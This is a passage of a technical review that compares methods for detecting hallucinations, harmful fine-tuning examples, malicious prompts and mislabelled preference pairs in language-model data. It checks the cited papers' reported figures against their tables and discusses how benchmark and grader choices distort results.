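Li, Zhang and colleagues report that PALE gains 6.55% over the competitive baseline, and elsewhere that it beats HaloScope by 6.5% on TruthfulQA with LLaMA. Their own table doesn't support this. PALE scores 73.20% on that test and HaloScope 70.16%, a difference of 3.04 points, while self-evaluation reaches 81.75%. On CoQA with the same model, six baselines beat PALE's 57.94%, the best of them by 16 points. The LLaMA results are doubtful anyway, as the previous section explained. With the other two models, OPT-6.7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, PALE beats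 the best rival on all four datasets, by 2.9 to 10.0 points.

TSV did better than PALE where their results overlap. On Qwen-2.5-7B, TSV reached 87.3% on TruthfulQA and 79.8% on TriviaQA, against 83.7% and 78.3% for PALE. The two papers seem to use the same test data, so a few dozen labels probably helped more than unlimited synthetic answers.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also builds its test data by inserting errors, because natural ones are infrequent. A detector may then learn to recognise the inserted errors instead of natural ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, warns that performance on synthetic data may not transfer to natural failures. *HalOmi* (2023) compared detectors on ordinary machine translations and on translations from a deliberately disturbed model, and concluded that findings from the disturbed model would probably not carry over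 to ordinary translations.

The drop in detection performance from synthetic errors to real outputs is clearest in image restoration, where a model can invent details that were never in the picture. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector on synthetic errors. Its AUROC was 91% on new synthetic errors that contradicted the input, 77% on those that didn't, and 73% on real outputs. These results come from one small detector in a different field.

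Some evidence also supports using synthetic data. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) matches the style of its synthetic false answers to real ones, so that a detector can't rely on wording. Detectors trained this way beat prompted language models by a large margin and generalised to other generators and tasks. However, generalising to another generator of synthetic errors is easier than generalising to a model's own mistakes.

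PALE's AUROCs already include any such loss, because the test answers come from the monitored model. PALE does not report results for the same score trained on the model's own labelled answers, which would show how much training on synthetic answers lowers the AUROC. In the previous section's comparison, CCS did better with the model's own answers than with human-written ones, which suggests that the loss may be substantial.

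### Choosing between them

| Method | Labels for training | Answers sampled per question | Access to the model | Assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | none, but about 25 to tell "true" from "false" | 1 | embeddings | truth is the most prominent yes-or-no feature |
| Semantic entropy | none | 5 to 10 | text, plus word probabilities in some versions | the model's false answers vary |
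| Semantic entropy probe | none | 1 in use, several per training question | embeddings | the same, and embeddings reflect the uncertainty |
| TSV | 32 to 64, plus 100 for validation | 1 | embeddings, with the ability to change them | the labelled set has the log's share of false answers |
| PALE | none | 1 | embeddings, plus a second model to write answers | requested errors resemble natural ones |

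A developer who rents a model and sees only its text has to compare repeated answers or ask the model to judge itself. For developers with access to the weights, TSV has the best published results of these methods, and most teams can afford the labels it needs. MIND needs no human labels and did nearly as well as full labelling in *OpenHalDet*. No paper compares TSV with MIND, so it is worth running both. Semantic entropy probes make more sense when nobody can check the answers, as with questions at the edge of a specialist field. PALE could help when a service is new and has no log yet. CCS is hard to recommend for deployment logs because it is known to struggle with distracting features and when false answers are rare, and both conditions are normal there.

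## Cleaning prompts, fine-tuning data and preference data

The detectors described so far check a model's inputs or answers during use. The same filters can also screen the examples that will train the next model, but the last step changes. A detector trains a classifier on the candidate outliers, and that classifier can ignore filtering mistakes that share no pattern. Data cleaning usually deletes the candidates and trains the model on everything else, so every harmful example the filter misses goes into training and every ordinary one it flags is lost.

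### Fine-tuning data

*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) presents SAFT, a method for filtering harmful examples out of fine-tuning data such as user conversations. SAFT runs each example through the model, takes its embedding at one layer and computes HaloScope's projection score without the singular-value weights. It deletes the examples that score above a threshold and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Like HaloScope, it needs 100 labelled examples to choose its settings.

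The main experiments set π between 10% and 30% and used 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels each pair as harmful or benign. The table shows the share of answers from the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B that a separate moderation model classified as harmful.

| Filter | π = 10% | π = 20% | π = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Asking the model whether each example is harmful | 35.2% | 37.9% | 40.5% |
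| Deleting as many examples as SAFT, at random | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.5% |
| SAFT | 27.6% | 29.1% | 29.6% |

The 27.8% reduction that Choi and colleagues emphasise is relative, a fall from 39.9% to 28.8% at a π of 25%. Random deletion reached 37.9% at the same π. It probably helps because four passes through a smaller dataset make fewer changes to the model's original safety training.

The filter is weak. At a π of 30%, its AUROC was 69%, 54% of the examples it flagged were harmful, and it caught 59% of all harmful examples. Out of 3,000 examples, it would delete about 530 harmful and 450 benign ones, leaving about 370 harmful examples among 2,020. This would reduce π only from 30% to 18%.

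Yet the model trained on this data gave fewer harmful answers than one trained only on examples labelled benign (29.6% against 32.0%). The two training sets are about the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. SAFT's benefit therefore can't come only from finding the examples labelled harmful. Choi and colleagues suggest that some examples labelled benign also damage safety and that SAFT removes them.

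Helpfulness hardly changed, but the measure may be too insensitive to detect a loss. It compares the model's answers with reference answers, and the score on one version, BLEURT, stayed above 0.50 even when a stricter threshold removed more than half of the data.

Choi and colleagues also tried SAFT on 3,000 dialogues from Anthropic-HH, a collection of human preferences about chatbot answers, where π is unknown. They still used labelled examples from BeaverTails to choose the settings. SAFT lowered the share of harmful answers from 18.70% to 14.79%, but deleting examples at random lowered it to 16.28%, about three fifths of the same improvement. Developers who try any cleaning method should also test random deletion, because comparing the method only with no cleaning counts the effect of training on less data as part of the filter's benefit.

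### Malicious prompts

User prompts are also mostly ordinary, with a few harmful examples mixed in. *VLMGuard* (Du, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a detector of harmful prompts for models that accept images as well as text. The method applies HaloScope's routine to the embedding of a prompt before the model answers it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the current version, and Du's thesis calls the method MLLMGuard.

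Fang and colleagues built logs with a π of 0.5%, much closer to real traffic than the 10% common in image experiments. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, the AUROC averaged 94.79% over three pairs of datasets, compared with 89.40% when GPT-5.4 judged the prompts. A detector trained on one pair of datasets reached 94.83% on another, while one trained on that second pair reached 98.06%.

A detector with a good AUROC still raises many false alarms when malicious prompts are rare. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for HaloScope, a detector with this AUROC that flags 5% of benign prompts catches about 74% of malicious ones. If 50 of 10,000 prompts were malicious, it would flag about 37 of them and about 500 benign ones.

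It is less clear how much the unlabelled prompts contribute. By the calculation in the section on HaloScope, when π is 0.5%, the top singular vector finds malicious prompts only if their distance from the benign prompts is at least about 14 times the spread of the benign prompts along their main direction. When π is 0.1%, the factor is about 32. Yet VLMGuard reached 88.16% on a log that contained a single malicious prompt. Fang and colleagues report stable results at a π of 90%, where the score should reverse.

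A likely explanation is that Fang and colleagues use 100 labelled prompts to choose the layer and the number of directions, based on how well the projection score ranks those prompts. The labelled set probably contains more malicious prompts than the log with a π of 0.5% from the same datasets, which contains only about five. Comparing the method with a classifier trained on the 100 labelled prompts alone would show how much the log adds.

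The classifier does correct a weakness of the raw score. When Fang and colleagues paraphrased benign prompts by translating them into another language and back, the prompts' projection scores rose and overlapped more with those of malicious prompts. The classifier kept the two groups further apart. Fang and colleagues also added 200 unusual but harmless prompts from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, to both the log and the test set. The classifier gave these prompts low scores, even though they lay further from the ordinary prompts than the malicious ones did. However, it had trained on other MMMU prompts, so this did not test it on an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

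### Preference data

Developers also train chatbots on preferences. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the model learns to write more answers like it. The filters above are poorly suited to finding mistakes in this data, because a mislabelled pair may be two ordinary answers ranked in the wrong order, with nothing unusual in the text. Finding the mistake requires a second judgement of which answer is better.

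In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked annotators' choices in Anthropic-HH using eight reward models, which had been trained on other preference data to score answers. For each pair of answers, they counted how many of the models gave the higher score to the one the annotator had chosen.

| Reward models that agree with the annotator | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
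|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

Together, the first two rows cover the more than 25% of the data found to have "low or no agreement" with the reward models. This figure measures disagreement, and the share of wrong labels is probably lower. To find out why the labels and reward models disagreed, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each row and had three people label every pair. Unlike the original annotators, these annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

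In the first row, they looked at the pairs where most of the new annotators also rejected the original label, and attributed 64% of these to mistakes. Other disagreements came from differences in taste, such as over travel tips, or from different views of how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Many pairs contained two bad answers, so the original annotator had to choose arbitrarily between them.

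Source-Aware Cleaning turns these findings into three rules:

1. If no reward model agrees with the annotator, swap the label.
2. If one to three agree and the pair is about harmlessness, delete it, because both answers are often bad.
3. Keep everything else, including pairs that divide people by taste.

The first two rules swap 7% of the labels and delete 8% of the pairs, changing about 15% of the dataset in total. The method relies on reward models trained elsewhere and on knowing which half of the dataset a pair came from, and an unlabelled log of preferences would include neither.

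Yeh and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the original data and another on the cleaned data, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied on 77%. With three other training methods, it won or tied on between 71% and 73%. Counting ties as successes inflates these figures. For example, if a fifth of comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each score 60%.

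They also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, with each model tested on its own test set. If the cleaning rules also left fewer doubtful pairs in the second test set, some of the gain comes from an easier test.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a later benchmark by the same research group, suggests that swapping labels is risky. It compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. Several of the methods used a committee of six reward models. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the answers of the resulting Llama-3-8B models.

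| Rule | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| All six disagree: swap | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| All six disagree: delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Most disagree: swap | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most disagree: delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |

Swapping helped only on Anthropic-HH, the dataset from which Yeh and colleagues derived their rules. Deleting pairs that most of the committee disagreed with scored highest on all four datasets. It also scored higher than leaving the data uncleaned in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training method, and in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and base model.

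In the PKU-SafeRLHF column, though, deleting the pairs that all six models flagged halved the score, while deleting those pairs plus others raised it by a third. Label quality alone can't easily explain this, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

Both studies clean data with reward models and also use reward models or another language model to evaluate the results. If the cleaning and evaluating models share a preference, for example for direct answers over follow-up questions, cleaning will strengthen it and this will look like an improvement in the evaluation. Yeh and Li found that GPT-4o agreed well with human judgements on 50 examples, but they point out that without correct labels nobody can measure how many bad pairs a method finds or how many good ones it deletes.

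Other researchers change the training method instead. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* introduces Hölder-DPO, a loss function that limits the influence of badly mislabelled pairs and estimates the clean distribution from the noisy data. This approach is closer to the work on unlabelled mixtures in earlier sections than to cleaning by committee. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues object that DPO treats pairs on which annotators disagreed the same as pairs on which they were unanimous, and propose a training method that accounts for how reliable the feedback is.

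### Does harmfulness have a direction of its own?

SAFT assumes that harmful examples stand out along the directions in which embeddings vary most. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) challenges a similar assumption about a model's weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues subtracted a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and found the main directions of the difference. Several defences treat these as "safety directions" and restrict later fine-tuning accordingly.

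Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, keeping the top quarter of the directions gave 53% accuracy on maths problems, compared with 50% for random directions. Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.80, compared with 1.65 for random directions. Both kinds of training were more effective along these directions than along random ones. When they fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the same directions, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together.

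These results don't directly test SAFT, which uses embeddings to decide which examples to delete and never changes weights along a chosen direction. A model could represent harmful and harmless text differently even if learning from either changed the same weights.

Ponkshe and colleagues' last experiment is more relevant because it uses embeddings. They ran 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model and measured how much the main directions of the sets' embeddings overlapped. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable.

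The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose harmless prompts lie at (x, 0) and harmful ones at (x, 1), with x anywhere between −10 and 10. Both sets vary most along the horizontal axis, so their main directions are identical, yet a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them perfectly. A classifier trained with labels would find that line, but SAFT would filter along the horizontal axis, so its choice of which examples to delete would be unrelated to harm.

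So classifiers that use embeddings may still work, but the experiment is evidence against filters that rely on the top singular vector pointing towards harm. SAFT's AUROC of 69% is consistent with this. SAFT's task is also harder than Ponkshe and colleagues describe, because it takes its directions from the unlabelled mixture, not from a harmful dataset as they write.

### Risk scores that carry over between models

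*DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. It is meant to give each example a risk score that a developer can compute once and reuse for any model. The method also uses subspaces, but it uses labels to find them.

Wu and colleagues take a set of harmful requests, each paired with an unsafe and a safe response, and run them through three models from different families. In each model they pick the three layers whose weights most affect refusals, and find the 16 main directions for the unsafe responses and the 16 for the safe ones. For an example with embedding $h$, and a set of directions $U$, the share of the embedding's squared length that lies along those directions is

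$$\phi(h,U)=\frac{\|UU^{\top}h\|^2}{\|h\|^2},\qquad \text{risk}(h)=\phi(h,U_{\text{unsafe}})-\phi(h,U_{\text{safe}}).$$

If 40% of the squared length lies along the unsafe directions and 25% along the safe ones, the risk is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. DataShield averages this risk over the three models and deletes the riskiest 20% of the examples. A second version scores stretches of text within a response. It leaves the risky stretches in place as context but doesn't train the model to produce them.

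Tests on four other models used Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, on two sets of requests. Averaged over the tests, the rate was 48.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 42.4% after deleting a random 20% of the data, 15.1% after DataShield's deletions, and 14.9% after masking stretches of text. The best competing filter averaged 23.7%. DataShield also had lower rates than filters that computed their scores on the target model itself, which suggests that the risk carries over between models.

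In an ablation on Dolly, Wu and colleagues filtered examples only by their similarity to unsafe responses. Qwen3-4B then complied with 37.8% of the requests in one set, compared with 34.6% after no filtering. When they subtracted the similarity to safe responses from the score, compliance fell to 7.6%. Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern. Unsafe directions alone therefore seem to capture much that is unrelated to safety, as Ponkshe and colleagues would predict, and the score seems to be useful because of the contrast with safe responses, which SAFT lacks.

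Deleting the riskiest examples reportedly lowered the general usefulness score by only 0.4 or 0.5 points in all eight combinations of model and dataset, while random deletion lowered it by 1.6 or 1.7 points in all eight. Scores for four different models would normally vary more than that, so a developer should measure the loss again. Wu and colleagues leave specialised fields such as medicine and law, and languages other than English, to future work.

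### What a wrong deletion costs

If a filter deletes a reasonable training example, the mistake is harder to notice than a detector's false alarm, because no user gets a refusal to complain about. The model may just become worse at that kind of question.

A filter that removes text with unusual embeddings disproportionately deletes rare topics, languages and writing styles as well as harmful text. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an assistant on 3,000 conversations, of which 40 are from parents whose child has swallowed medicine. A filter might delete 35 of these because they are rare and worded like dangerous requests. The average test score would barely change, since such questions make up 1.3% of the total, but the assistant would have lost most of its examples of how to handle this emergency.

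When 30% of the examples were harmful (π = 30%), SAFT deleted roughly 22% of the benign ones. With the same error rates, a filter applied to 3,000 examples with a π of 1% would delete about 18 harmful examples and 640 benign ones, so 97% of the deletions would be mistakes. A fixed quota like DataShield's 20% has a similar problem, because it deletes 600 of 3,000 examples no matter how few are risky.

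Deleting the pairs that a committee flags also removes particular kinds of data. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the majority vote had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many greetings, vague questions and requests that lacked necessary information, which they regard as low-quality prompts. But real users often write such prompts, and a model trained without them gets less practice at asking what the user meant. Yeh and colleagues kept pairs on which people disagree because of taste, to preserve the variety of human preferences.

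Setting flagged examples aside is therefore safer than deleting them at once. As with candidate outliers, reading 100 of them can show whether they share a topic, language or source. A separate test set for each rare but important group then shows whether the model got worse on that group. For preference data, Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck labels that contradict every reward model, which would be 7% of the pairs in Anthropic-HH.

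## Testing a detector under distribution shift

Nearly all of the detection results so far come from seen-outlier tests. Du and colleagues, for example, put 70% of most outlier collections into the simulated log and tested on the remaining 30%. If the log contains photographs of house numbers, the detector only has to learn to recognise house numbers. Next month's unfamiliar inputs may be of a different kind, so these scores are closer to a best case than to the performance we should expect in deployment.

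### Outliers from a new source

Du and colleagues also ran an unseen-outlier test. They kept CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, but took the log's outliers from 300K Random Images, a varied collection of web pictures, with π at 0.1, and tested on the usual five sets. The table shows FPR95. It includes the distance-based detector KNN+, which has the best average on CIFAR-10 among methods that use only ordinary data and so indicates what a developer could get without a log.

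| Test outliers | KNN+, no log | SAL, seen | SAL, unseen | WOODS, seen | WOODS, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.99% | 0.02% | 4.94% | 0.15% | 5.70% |
| Places | 24.69% | 2.57% | 14.76% | 12.49% | 19.14% |
| Textures | 9.65% | 0.90% | 11.60% | 5.95% | 17.92% |
| Scenes, cropped | 2.95% | 0.07% | 2.73% | 0.22% | 1.31% |
| Scenes, shrunk | 11.22% | 0.01% | 3.46% | 0.03% | 4.13% |
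| Average | 10.30% | 0.71% | 7.50% | 3.77% | 9.64% |

SAL improves on KNN+ by 9.6 points when the test outliers match those in the log, but by only 2.8 points on unseen outliers, where KNN+ is better on house numbers and textures. Some of the drop may come from shorter training, because the unseen tests used 50 passes through the data and the seen tests used 100. SAL's lead over WOODS also shrinks on unseen outliers, and WOODS has a slightly higher average AUROC there (97.9% against 97.5%).

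Performance drops much more when CIFAR-100 is the ordinary data. Abbas and colleagues put 300K Random Images in the log and tested on house numbers. FPR95 was 41.29% for Medix and 69.41% for WOODS, although both had scored below 0.2% with house numbers in the log. Outlier exposure's FPR95 rose from 2.86% to 68.80%. Every method that learned from the log did worse than ASH, which doesn't use a log and has an FPR95 of 21.36% on the same outliers.

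Medix's large lead over WOODS in this test also depends on the measure. Its AUROC was 87.25% and that of WOODS was 86.76%, a gap smaller than the reported spread. If Abbas and colleagues chose Medix's settings here as they did in their main experiments, by picking those with the best OOD performance, the house numbers weren't completely unseen either.

### Why the loss varies so much

The last step of SAL trains a classifier to separate ordinary inputs from the log's outliers, but that training doesn't determine how the classifier treats inputs unlike both. Suppose the embeddings of ordinary inputs lie near (0, 0) and those of the log's outliers near (6, 0). A linear classifier would put its boundary at about x = 3. A new kind of outlier at (0, 6) would get the same score as a typical ordinary input, and one at (−6, 0) would score as more ordinary than any ordinary input. A detector that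 measures distance from the ordinary examples would reject both.

Real detectors do better than this, because fine-tuning starts from a classifier that already represents familiar and unfamiliar images somewhat differently. How much better depends on that classifier. KNN+ has an FPR95 of 2.99% on house numbers when the ordinary data is CIFAR-10 and 32.21% when it is CIFAR-100. Performance can therefore fall much further on CIFAR-100 if a detector can't use what it learned from the log. WOODS scored 5.70% in one unseen test on house numbers and 69.41% in the other, probably mainly because of this difference in ordinary data, though the two research groups' set-ups also differed in other ways.

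The same reasoning explains why SAL loses 12.2 points on places but only 4.9 on house numbers. Photographs of places are hard to tell from ordinary images without examples, so the log helped more there. The ratio of the unseen figure to the seen one gives the opposite impression, because it is about 250 for house numbers (4.94% against 0.02%) and only 6 for places (14.76% against 2.57%). Differences in percentage points are more useful because they show directly how many more outliers get through.

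Even on CIFAR-100, training on a log whose outliers differed from the test outliers helped. The plain classifier's energy score, which WOODS builds on, has an FPR95 of 85.82% on house numbers, and training on random images lowered this by 16 points. However, other methods lower it by more at no risk.

Real logs contain many kinds of outliers, and one result from Du and colleagues suggests what to expect from them. They held back 1% of 300K Random Images as a test set, on which FPR95 was 10.20% for SAL and 19.82% for WOODS. This is a seen-outlier test, yet WOODS did worse on it than on any of the five unseen sets. If the log was the usual size, it contained under 3,000 outliers on a huge range of subjects, so the detector had only a few examples of each.

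A developer can reduce the risk by running a distance-based detector next to the trained one and rejecting an input if either flags it. If each flags 2.5% of the reference set, the two together flag at most 5%. The pair keeps most of the trained detector's advantage on familiar kinds of outlier and adds some protection against new ones.

### Outliers that look ordinary

Near-OOD tests use outliers that closely resemble the ordinary data. Du and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. CIFAR-10 has classes for cars and trucks, for example, and CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks and buses. With π at 0.1, FPR95 was 24.51% for SAL and 38.92% for WOODS. SAL would therefore accept about 245 of every 1,000 such outliers as ordinary, compared with about 7 of every 1,000 far outliers in the seen tests.

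The filter is probably part of the reason. If the classifier confidently classifies a pickup truck as a truck, the gradient is small, so SAL's filter excludes the image from the candidate outliers.

In a second test, the first 50 categories of CIFAR-100 were ordinary and the last 50 were outliers. SAL had an FPR95 of 29.71% and WOODS 41.28%, while their accuracy on the ordinary images was about the same (73.86% and 74.17%). SAL's advantage over WOODS was therefore larger on these near outliers than on far ones.

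These are still seen-outlier tests, because the log and the test set contain different pictures from the same categories. For a picture of a pickup truck in the test set, the log contains many other pictures of pickup trucks. A harder test would put half of the outlier categories in the log and test on the other half.

Du and colleagues came closer to that with Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 categories, many of them similar to CIFAR-100's. One version crops the photographs and the other shrinks them. They trained with one version in the log and tested on the other. SAL's FPR95 was 43.11% on the shrunk pictures and 19.30% on the cropped ones, against 57.52% and 29.48% for the best competing method. Both versions have the same categories, so a detector that had learned only what the pictures show should still work after the change. They don't report the matching seen-outlier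 results, so it is unclear how much of the 43.11% comes from the change of format and how much from the difficulty of the pictures.

Ordinary engineering changes can alter the outliers. If an app starts compressing uploads differently, the outliers will look different from those in the old log even though users are sending the same things.

### A different share of outliers

Du and colleagues also varied π in the log from 0.05 to 0.9, with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data. The table shows the average FPR95 over the five outlier sets and SAL's result on Places, the set where it changed most.

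| π in the log | Outlier exposure | WOODS | SAL | SAL on places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.61% | 9.33% | 2.79% | 6.21% |
| 0.1 | 18.89% | 7.80% | 1.88% | 3.53% |
| 0.2 | 18.15% | 8.29% | 1.73% | 2.80% |
| 0.5 | 14.26% | 6.74% | 1.40% | 1.27% |
| 0.9 | 7.10% | 3.64% | 1.75% | 2.79% |

Outlier exposure treats the whole log as outliers, so it improves steadily as the fraction of outliers in the log rises. SAL filters the log first, so its performance hardly changes. SAL does slightly worse at a fraction of 0.9 than at 0.5, but the difference is about a third of a point and could be noise. All results in the table use seen outliers.

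The experiment varies π in the training log but doesn't test what happens when π changes after training. FPR95 can't show this effect, because it measures only the share of outliers that the detector accepts. For example, a detector that rejects 5% of ordinary inputs and accepts 5% of outliers has an FPR95 of 5% at any π, but 68% of its flags are correct when π is 0.1 and only 16% when π is 0.01. A test report should therefore include the share of correct flags at the π the developer expects.

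### Do hallucination detectors transfer?

A detector trained on last month's answers will be used on next month's, which may concern other topics. The best-known evidence that HaloScope can handle this comes from an experiment that transferred only its scoring step between datasets. In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li took the main directions of variation from the embeddings of TriviaQA answers, used them to score TruthfulQA answers, and then trained the classifier on those TruthfulQA answers. The classifier's AUROC was 76.26%, compared with 78.64% when the directions also came from TruthfulQA.

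The loss of 2.4 points is small, and with about 204 test answers it could be due to chance. The small loss suggests that the directions along which true and false answers differ are partly shared between trivia questions and common misconceptions. But a developer who had unlabelled answers from the new topic would have little reason to reuse directions from another topic, because computing new ones takes little compute. The case that matters in deployment is one where the classifier itself has never seen answers on the new topic, which Du, Xiao and Li leave to future work.

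The evidence on complete transfer in related work is mixed. VLMGuard, the detector of malicious prompts from the previous section, lost about three points of AUROC when it was transferred to another pair of datasets. Canavan and colleagues' probe, trained on number comparisons, did well on harder tasks with a 70-billion-weight model but poorly with an 8-billion-weight one. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, notes in its review of earlier work that classifiers trained on labelled embeddings often fail to generalise across domains, but it doesn't test this. Chen and colleagues describe training on one hallucination benchmark and testing on another as a promising direction for future work.

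A hallucination detector's score can fall sharply between two datasets that pose the same task, in this case answering questions about supplied documents. ReDeEP, a detector based on the model's attention to the document, had an F1 score of 0.630 on the older dataset, RAGTruth, and 0.535 on TRIVIA+, whose creators report both scores. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught, and 1 is perfect. About 35% of the TRIVIA+ answers contain hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every answer would score about 0.52, and ReDeEP is therefore almost useless there. It also couldn't process between 14% and 22% of the answers because the documents were too long.

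All the detectors that Chen and colleagues compared on TRIVIA+ did worse on longer documents. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 0.725 on documents under 1,000 characters and 0.504 on those over 5,000. Asking a language model to judge each answer was more robust, with the score falling from 0.712 to 0.621. A company that tests its detector on short help pages and later connects the assistant to full contracts should expect a similar drop, even if the topics stay the same.

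### How the test answers are graded

Every AUROC for a hallucination detector depends on how the test answers are labelled as true or false. The main experiments with HaloScope count an answer as true if it scores above 0.5 on BLEURT, a small language model that rates how similar a text is to a reference answer. Du, Xiao and Li also report that their results hold up with ROUGE, which measures shared words.

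ROUGE makes some predictable mistakes. The common version finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, computes its length as a share of each text, and combines the two shares into one score. Researchers usually count an answer as true if it scores above 0.3. If the reference answer is "1932", an answer of $n$ words that includes "1932" scores $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.33 for five words and 0.29 for six. The correct answer "The town's library opened in 1932" has six words, so it counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "It opened in 1932", the wrong answer "It opened in 1923" shares three of four words, scores 0.75 and counts as true.

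*The Illusion of Progress* had three people each grade 200 answers from a Mistral model. The people confirmed only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations, compared with 74% of those marked by a language model acting as judge (GPT-4o mini, from 2024). ROUGE and the judge each caught 96% of the real hallucinations. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed, so the error rates on ordinary answers are probably lower.

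They then scored six detectors twice, once with each grader. The table shows the average AUROC of four of these detectors over three question sets. EigenScore and eRank use the model's embeddings.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 72.5% | 73.7% | 57.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 75.1% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 71.2% |
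| EigenScore | 76.3% | 68.6% | 81.7% | 65.6% |
| eRank | 76.5% | 63.8% | 76.5% | 61.1% |

On Llama, eRank falls from first to last of these four. The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports a drop of "up to 45.9%", which refers to perplexity's fall from 85.2% to 58.4% on one question set with Mistral. The 45.9% is the difference of 26.8 percentage points divided by the lower score, 58.4%. The paper also concludes that performance drops steeply for all methods, but three of the six detectors did slightly better on Llama with the judge.

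Answer length explains much of the pattern. False answers tended to be longer in these tests, and ROUGE marked practically every answer of more than 100 tokens as false, regardless of whether it was. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. A detector that mostly measures length will therefore look excellent if the grader also penalises length. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, the AUROC under ROUGE rose from 85.2% to 96.4% on one question set, without any change in content.

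Answer length is also somewhat useful for detection. With the judge as grader and five example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 72.1% on Llama and 71.3% on Mistral, compared with 74.7% and 69.4% for EigenScore. The example answers also brought the results under the two graders closer together, probably because they led the models to answer briefly. On Llama, eRank's gap between graders shrank from 12.7 points to 2.9.

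These tests included neither HaloScope nor BLEURT, so it would be wrong to subtract 10 or 20 points from HaloScope's results. There is still reason to doubt those results. Like BLEURT, BERTScore uses a small language model to compare texts, and it agreed with the judge less well than ROUGE did on both models. If BLEURT has similar faults, getting the same results with ROUGE is only weak evidence that they are correct, because both metrics could misgrade long answers in the same way. HaloScope is also vulnerable to this kind of error because it looks for the directions in which answers vary most, and length could easily be one of them. Rescoring the original answers with a better grader and reporting the AUROC of length alone would resolve this doubt.

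Replacing ROUGE with a language-model judge creates a different problem, because the judge can inflate a detector's score. Chen and colleagues graded the same detectors against labels from a language model and against human labels. A language model prompted with a few examples to act as a detector had an F1 score of 0.929 against the machine labels and 0.692 against the human ones. The detector and the judge probably made the same mistakes, which then counted as correct answers. The inflation was much smaller for a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which scored 0.708 against the machine labels and 0.663 against the human ones.

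The judge seems to be reliable when it compares a short answer with a known correct one, but much less reliable when it checks an answer against a long document. On TRIVIA+, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with about 77% for single annotators. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

The test also needs a rule for treating refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, so a detector can score higher by recognising refusals. This is easy, and it doesn't help a developer who wants to catch false statements.

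### What a good hallucination benchmark needs

Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a benchmark should have:

1. The false answers are a model's own mistakes, and nobody wrote them or asked for them.
2. People have checked the test labels.
3. The tasks involve long documents, which are common in practice and hard to check.
4. The training labels contain realistic errors, such as those of a careless annotator or an automatic judge.
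5. The false answers include both contradictions of the source and claims that the source doesn't support.
6. The answers come from several language models.
7. The questions come from several domains.

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they reviewed has all seven, so they built TRIVIA+. They regard the first two as essential, and their results support this for the first. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B reached an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a language model wrote false answers on request, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, which contain natural mistakes. A detector can score well on HaluEval, as on other synthetic errors, by recognising the wording of the false answers.

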